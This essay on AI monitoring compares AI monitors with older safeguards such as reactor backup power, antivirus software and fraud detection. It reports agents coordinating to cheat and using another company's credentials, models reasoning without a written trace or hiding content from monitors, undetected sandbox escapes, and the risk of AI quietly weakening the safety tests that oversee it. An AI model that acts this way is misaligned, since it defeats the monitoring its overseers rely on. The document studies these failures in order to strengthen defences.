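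When two monitors miss the same misbehavior, the harm to whoever relies on them is the same whatever the cause. Suppose a monitor misses 20 percent of misbehavior. Adding a second monitor with the same miss rate and independent errors would reduce the joint miss rate to 4 percent. But if 15 percent of cases are too hard for any available model, the two together still miss about 15.3 percent, even if their other errors are independent, and adding more available models will not bring the figure below 15 percent.

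The remedy for a shared failure depends on its cause. A defect in one family of models is a reason to use another family, whereas a case that is hard for every model calls for better evidence or a check that is not an AI model. In tests on payment approvals, Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors that read separate records failed together less than monitors that shared one. But separate evidence is not always the better choice, since two tests contradicted Zinner's prediction that changing the source of evidence would help more than changing the model and the service that ran it.

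### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another directly. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. METR found that most of the information and ideas they then shared were ways to cheat. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that came from this coordinator. Within three days of the first message, most of the agents then using the board had joined the attack.

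METR studied only agents that had used the board, so its figures do not show how many would have cheated on their own. Many had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board. But METR believed the group achieved things that even long-running agents could not have achieved alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A monitor that reviews one transcript at a time could miss a group effort like this, since each agent may do only a small part of it.

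Spot checks are also less informative when cheating spreads from agent to agent. Suppose 1 percent of a company's 10,000 agents cheat on an average day. If they act independently, about 100 cheat every day, and a random sample of 500 agents would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if cheating spreads, there may be no cheaters on nine days out of ten and 1,000 on the tenth. Auditors who find no cheating in one day's sample then learn little about the next day.

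Agents in a group may also leave safety to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility in people. After getting access to another company's credentials, one of the attacking agents noted that nobody on the message board had posted a "hold" against using them and concluded it was free to try. Another announced a higher-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

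METR also thought that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The agents had developed rules for vetoing one another's plans, but these were meant to coordinate their work, not to keep it within OpenAI's limits. These cases do not show how common the pattern is, but they are a reason to use a separate monitor rather than have a group of agents watch one another.

### Why monitoring is becoming harder

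A monitor's success depends partly on the agent it monitors. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, after 25 interviews with experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues described in *Loss of Oversight* how monitorability could decline. AISI then tracked monitorability in pre-release tests of new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

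Monitoring a model's written reasoning relies partly on the model needing to write it out to solve hard problems. To test whether models need to, AISI gave them mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. If a model can do more without writing, its written reasoning may leave out more of what a monitor needs.

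Mathematics may not be typical of other work, but a separate estimate on a broader set of tasks was similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain-of-thought reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

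AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows how well models can do this when instructed, but not how often they would do it unprompted.

In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor read only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model that AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT reached 32 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

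The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of the model's runs in which it refused to try. If refusals were equally common in every sandbox, about 16 percent of all runs in the weakest sandbox ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the released model may behave differently.

The figure also combines a model's ability to escape with its ability to go unnoticed. If the monitor catches half of all escapes, a model that escapes in 30 percent of its attempts would have an undetected escape rate of 15 percent, and one that escapes in 90 percent would have a rate of 45 percent. The increase is still bad for a company that relies on the monitor, but it is not by itself evidence that monitors have become worse at recognizing escapes.

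OpenAI had warned users of a similar decline when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, saying the model showed "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its written reasoning, The Stack reported. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that this kind of monitoring was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had no good substitute. AISI still considers monitors useful but found no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

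OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI's researchers called the ability to work without written reasoning and the ability to control what is written imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Developers use most of these techniques to make their models more capable, so keeping models monitorable may mean giving up some of that improvement.

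## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

AI monitors have a short record, and the models they watch are changing quickly. The older safeguards have had more time to fail, so they offer some evidence about what makes this kind of safeguard work.

| Safeguard | What it shares with the hazard | Main benefit | Worst failure | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
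| Nuclear backup power | The plant's site and electrical network | Cools the reactor when the grid fails | Fukushima: a tsunami flooded the backup power equipment | Little at Fukushima; at Forsmark, two of four power trains survived a surge |
| Digital shutdown and fault detection | Digital equipment, sensors, networks | More accurate protection that can test itself | Davis-Besse: a worm disabled a safety display | The reactor held no fuel, and its protection functions kept working |
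| Separately written programs | The specification, and inputs that are hard for everyone | A vote can overrule one bad program | Joint failures in experiments; no known disaster in service | Airbus pilots also have some mechanical controls |
| Antivirus software | The operating system, captured malware | Blocks nearly all common malware | More than two million Sefnit infections on protected computers | Microsoft's separate removal tool |
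| Security software in the kernel | Full control of the machine | Blocks attacks before they take effect | CrowdStrike: 8.5 million computers crashed | The faulty file went out for only 78 minutes |
| Worms against worms | The network and the security flaw | Patched some neglected computers | Welchia disrupted the US Navy and Air Canada | Airline staff worked by hand |
| Prescribed fire | Fire, fuel and weather | Makes later wildfires less severe | Hermits Peak and Calf Canyon: 340,000 acres burned | Little; the contingency crews were far away |
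| Fraud detection | Payment and benefit data | Stops much of the fraud that thieves attempt | Michigan: tens of thousands of false fraud findings | Later reviews, court cases and refunds |
| AI monitors | Training data, base models, text the agent wrote | Review more material than people can read | An AI auditor's summary obscured a malicious change | Investigators looked at the case themselves |

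These cases are not a random sample. Disasters lead to long investigations, while a safeguard that works without incident for decades may get none, so the record probably makes such safeguards look worse than they are. Many of the cases also lack a comparison. Nobody knows, for example, how much card fraud Britain would have had without fraud detection.

With only eight cases, chance alone could also produce a convincing pattern. Suppose an explanation has nothing to do with success and has a 50 percent chance of matching each case. It would still match at least six of the eight about 14 percent of the time. With five such explanations, the chance that at least one matches six or more cases is about 54 percent. The cases that do not fit an explanation therefore deserve as much attention as those that do.

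### Separate evidence

A check catches more errors when its evidence does not come from the thing it is checking. Bank customers provide such separate evidence when they correct fraud models. Mistakes got through when it was missing, as with CrowdStrike's validator and Michigan's averaged wages.

Antivirus software does not fit this explanation. Its makers learn mostly from captured samples, yet it works well against common malware. Records of past cases seem to be enough when a hazard keeps returning in a similar form. Separate evidence matters more for hazards that nobody has recorded yet.

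People also have to use the evidence they have. At Las Dispensas, the temperatures the crew had recorded implied humidity half what the meter showed, but the burn continued.

### Ground truth that arrives soon

A safeguard improves faster when its operators quickly learn which of its decisions were wrong. A bank customer can clear a wrongly blocked payment by text message within minutes. In Michigan, the software made fraud findings for almost two years before the agency stopped it, and the state was still reviewing those findings in 2017.

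Nuclear power is an exception, because serious accidents are too rare to provide much ground truth. Engineers compensate with pessimistic assumptions, regular tests and spare equipment. In the 2025 blackout, for example, backup power kept all seven Spanish reactors safe. Prescribed fire is another exception, because managers rarely learn whether a particular burn prevented a wildfire.

Ground truth can also arrive quickly but too late, as it did for CrowdStrike, which had already sent its faulty file to everyone.

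### Limited reach and staged release

The CrowdStrike outage is the best evidence for limiting how far a mistake can spread. Sending the update to 1 percent of the machines first would have prevented nearly all of the crashes. The same limit matters when removing malware from other people's computers. The FBI could stop sending its PlugX removal command at any time, but Welchia's author could not recall the worm.

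Prescribed fire and fraud detection are poor fits for the idea that limiting a safeguard's reach contains its failures. Crews burn one small unit at a time, but the fire can escape the unit, so a limit helps only if the safeguard can't spread beyond that limit. In fraud detection, thousands of banks share one detector, and there is no publicly known case of it failing them jointly.

Limited reach explains the size of failures better than it explains whether they happen. It is still the best supported of the five explanations, because the harm from one faulty update grows directly with the number of machines that receive it.

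### A fallback that works without the technology

When Welchia disrupted Air Canada's computers, staff checked in passengers by hand, which was slower but good enough for a while. Davis-Besse's protection functions also kept working when the plant lost its display.

A fallback has to act before the harm is done. Operators at Forsmark took 22 minutes to restore power to two trains by hand, which was soon enough because the other two trains were cooling the core. At Las Dispensas, the contingency crews were nearly two hours away from a fire that escaped control within minutes. Banks have no human fallback for the instant check on a payment.

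Some fallbacks depend on the technology, and nobody notices until the fallback fails. Forsmark's diesel generators were a backup for its battery supply, but two of them could not connect without that supply. McAfee's faulty update cut computers off from the network that would have delivered the correction.

### An opponent who adapts slowly or not at all

Unlike fires and reactors, thieves and malware authors change their behavior to get around safeguards. As a result, antivirus software works less well against new malware, and payment fraud has shifted toward smaller thefts and scams.

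Yet of the eight past cases, only antivirus software had its worst failure because an adapting opponent was trying to get past it. Slammer reached Davis-Besse by spreading at random. The other failures came from a tsunami, shared programming mistakes, a faulty rule, an apparently well-meant worm, an escaped fire and a bad method of averaging wages.

Whether a safeguard faces an opponent seems to affect how quickly it loses its value. Defenders have more reason to worry that large, sudden failures will come from their own updates and assumptions than from an opponent.

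### How extra safeguards can backfire

A common response to a failed safeguard is to add another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US authorities rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that such efforts could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes Sagan's three reasons:

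- The additions are seldom independent, so a common-cause failure can disable them all.
- People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too, which Sagan calls shirking.
- People take more risks because they believe the system is safer, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

A backup can fail in a way that looks like the disaster it is meant to detect. During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the base stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. Forden (2009), on the blog Arms Control Wonk, notes that if it had hit the base, the United States might have responded to an attack that had not happened.

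The past cases strongly support Sagan's point about common causes but give less support to the other two. At Las Dispensas, officials repeatedly approved an outdated burn plan, and a technical reviewer missed an absent calculation. Shirking could explain those failures, but so could haste. Norman blames shirking for the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently installed upside down despite reviews by more than 100 people. This explanation is a guess, because nobody knows whether fewer reviewers would have found the mistake.

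How much harm shirking does depends heavily on its strength. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard has a 0.75 chance of stopping an attack, and every added guard lowers each guard's individual chance, p, by 0.15. If one successful guard is enough, n guards succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tried milder assumptions, in which each addition cuts p by a percentage of its current value. The formula gives these chances of success:

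| Guards | Each addition subtracts 0.15 | Each addition cuts p by 15% | Each addition cuts p by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.998 |

Adding a third guard makes the site slightly less safe under Sagan's assumption, while extra guards keep helping under the mildest one. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption was right, and recommended using mock attacks to find out. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, though that result also depends on the simulation's assumptions. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security.

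Extra safeguards also need managing. A system with a backup, for example, needs a part that decides when to switch to it. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) notes that if engineers give this part its own backup, they need another part to manage that backup. At some point they have to rely on a part that has no backup and must work. An AI developer who adds a second monitor to watch the first has the same problem.

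### What automation leaves for people

Many safeguards rely on a person as the last check. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation can make that person's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators, often with little thought for how the operators will do them.

Operators then lose the skills they no longer practice. They usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

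Watching an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay alert for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, Bainbridge argued, then asking a person to check those decisions is "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

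People who review an AI monitor's alarms are in a similar position. They read many false alarms for each real one, and they have not followed the work that led to it. METR's investigators had this problem with the Hugging Face transcripts.

Operators can still intervene successfully, as Forsmark's did when they restored power by hand. Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular manual control or practice on a simulator. An AI company could have its reviewers examine some complete transcripts without seeing the monitor's verdict, which would maintain their skills and provide an independent check. It could also add transcripts with known misbehavior to their queue. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the automatic system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, but planted transcripts don't require the monitor to make more mistakes.

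Another option is to have AI check people's work instead of the reverse. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even an imperfect AI system can be a useful extra check on people, who get tired, overlook things and grow used to unsafe practices. It matters most that the AI and the people make different mistakes. This works well when a person can do the original task, but nobody can write or read everything that thousands of agents produce.

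### The reply from defense in depth

Defense in depth is the practice of using several layers of protection, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five levels for a nuclear plant:

1. Prevent abnormal operation.
2. Detect and control it if it occurs.
3. Use safety systems to control an accident.
4. Keep a severe accident from getting worse.
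5. Protect people outside the plant if radioactive material escapes.

This arrangement answers part of Sagan's criticism because the levels do different jobs at different stages, whereas an extra guard at the same gate repeats a job already being done. The IAEA's advisers also addressed overcompensation, writing that having several levels does not justify running a plant while one is missing.

But the reply depends on the layers being independent, which the 1996 guidance calls a key element. The tsunami at Fukushima was "an overwhelming common cause failure mechanism", according to NEI Magazine, which criticized designers for relying on the rule that a plant need only withstand any single failure. In *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the IAEA's advisers still considered defence in depth valid but wrote that plants needed more independence and diversity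 between levels.

*Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports that "defense in depth" has not always had a consistent meaning, even in nuclear regulation. A company can therefore claim defense in depth because it has several safeguards, without testing whether they fail together.

AI developers have adopted the same approach. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for making AI safe with seven ways they can fail, to find out how much the techniques' failures overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one. Sagan and the defenders of layered protection agree on the main point, that a new layer is worth little unless it fails at different times from the others.

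### Shared models and circular dependence

The lesson about shared software transfers well to AI. Two models trained on much of the same data, or built from the same base model, may have the same gaps, much as copies of one program have the same bugs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to computer security. If one such model writes a program, another defends it and a third tests it, all three may overlook the same kind of flaw, because a model would not search for a flaw that it would not come up with itself.

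Counting suppliers is a poor guide to diversity, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave and checking those measurements against actual failures. Zanolini found that published designs with several monitors rarely give them different sources of evidence, and usually combine their scores or let them vote.

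AI adds a further kind of dependence when it helps build its own oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument assumed that people would oversee the model at least as well as they oversee employees.

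Barrett and colleagues warned that this oversight might not stay independent. If AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logging software that later oversee AI, they create "a circular dependence". A model working on such code could slightly loosen the passing score on a safety test or add a rule that skips certain files. Either change is small enough to get through review. Months later, the developer might use the weakened test to approve a more capable model.

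The reviewers rated the plausibility of deliberate sabotage of this kind as low to moderate, but rising. They considered an innocent version highly plausible if oversight is weak. In that version, staff gradually give a reliable AI system more work and check it less, until nobody understands the safety software well enough to notice a fault. The six reviewers worked part-time, had limited contact with Google DeepMind, and were judging what could happen, not reporting something they had observed.

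The closest precedent is Ken Thompson's altered compiler, and David Wheeler's check with a second compiler suggests a remedy. A developer could have people or an unrelated model review every change to a monitor's ordinary code. The trained model inside the monitor is harder to check, because nobody can read its learned behavior the way a programmer reads source code.

### Where the comparison breaks down

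A virus scanner and a virus are both software, but the scanner has no tendency to help the virus. An AI monitor, however, might share the flaws of the model it watches, or even cooperate with it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the analysis model that adopted the attackers' point of view may have done so without intending to deceive.

Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* describes AI control, an approach that assumes the worst case, in which models are trying to defeat their safety measures, and looks for measures that still work. Human guards may be a better comparison for such models than pressure sensors, because a guard can change sides.

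Bunn discussed the risk of traitors among the guards at nuclear sites. If five guards face three attackers, one traitor among the five could be disastrous, but one among twenty should make little difference. With a larger force, a site can also require two people for any critical task. This reasoning depends on traitors being rare and acting separately. If twenty AI monitors are copies of one model, whatever leads one to help an agent may lead all twenty to do so.

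Unlike pressure gauges, AI monitors can also be misled by the content they read, and Zanolini notes that one malicious instruction can mislead several monitors. Adding a person does not necessarily solve the problem. According to Barrett and colleagues, models in one of Google DeepMind's own tests swayed human decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being detected.

On the other hand, AI monitors are much easier to test than most of the older safeguards. An AI company can give a monitor thousands of transcripts with planted misbehavior, while engineers can't put a working reactor through thousands of voltage surges. As with software, about 4,600 randomly chosen cases without a miss would support a miss rate of at most one in a thousand. The company can also give two monitors the same cases and count how often both fail, instead of guessing at β.

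That figure covers only misbehavior like the planted cases. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the 11 tests Google DeepMind used to measure a model's awareness of its situation were variations on one task, so the 11 amounted to about three distinct tests. Similarly, a company that planted 4,600 versions of ten kinds of sabotage would learn little about an eleventh kind.

The results also go out of date when the company changes the agent or the monitor. Testing is still a major advantage, because the company can repeat it for every new version. Bunn reported that mock attacks on nuclear sites were enormously valuable even though the guards knew when they were coming. A monitor should have fewer clues that it is being tested than the guards had, if planted transcripts look like ordinary ones.

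### Measures that follow from the past cases

The older cases support several measures for AI monitoring, though each has a limit:

| Measure | Past case that supports it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give monitors records that the agent can't write or edit | Michigan, where examiners could repeat the software's error by using its wage averages | The records may not show why the agent acted |
| Add a different kind of check, even a less accurate one | Microsoft's removal tool, which found malware that antivirus products had missed | Some misbehavior may be too subtle for every available check |
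| Test monitors together on planted misbehavior | The 1986 experiment, in which separately written programs failed together | Real misbehavior may look different |
| Release new agents, monitors and thresholds in stages | CrowdStrike's update | Rare faults appear only in a large first group |
| Pause the agent if the monitor gives no verdict | Control rods that drop into the core when the power fails | Stopping halfway can do harm in some tasks |
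| Keep a way to stop agents that does not use AI | The emergency signal that stopped the Xerox worm | Somebody has to notice the problem in time |
| Have people review a random sample of transcripts in full | The Montreal trial, in which inspections found threats the antivirus product had missed | Rare misbehavior requires a large sample |
| Require separate review when AI changes its own oversight | Wheeler's check for tampered compilers | Reviewers can inspect code more easily than a trained model |

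Staged release and a stop control have the strongest support and cost relatively little, so a company has few good reasons to omit them. Both also work against mistakes that nobody predicted. Separate records are probably the most neglected measure, since published designs rarely include them.

Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three, which is that dedicated workers get around safety measures that keep them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door. Barrett and colleagues list a similar risk at AI companies, where engineers may turn off an agent's permission requests to save time. A company should therefore reserve the slowest checks for actions that could do serious harm and let routine actions go ahead with lighter monitoring.

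A company could also guard against circular dependence by running an older, simpler monitor that current models have never modified alongside the new one. The older monitor would miss more, and agents might learn to evade it. But by the rule of thumb for backups, it could still be worth having if its mistakes are independent of the main monitor's, which the company can test.
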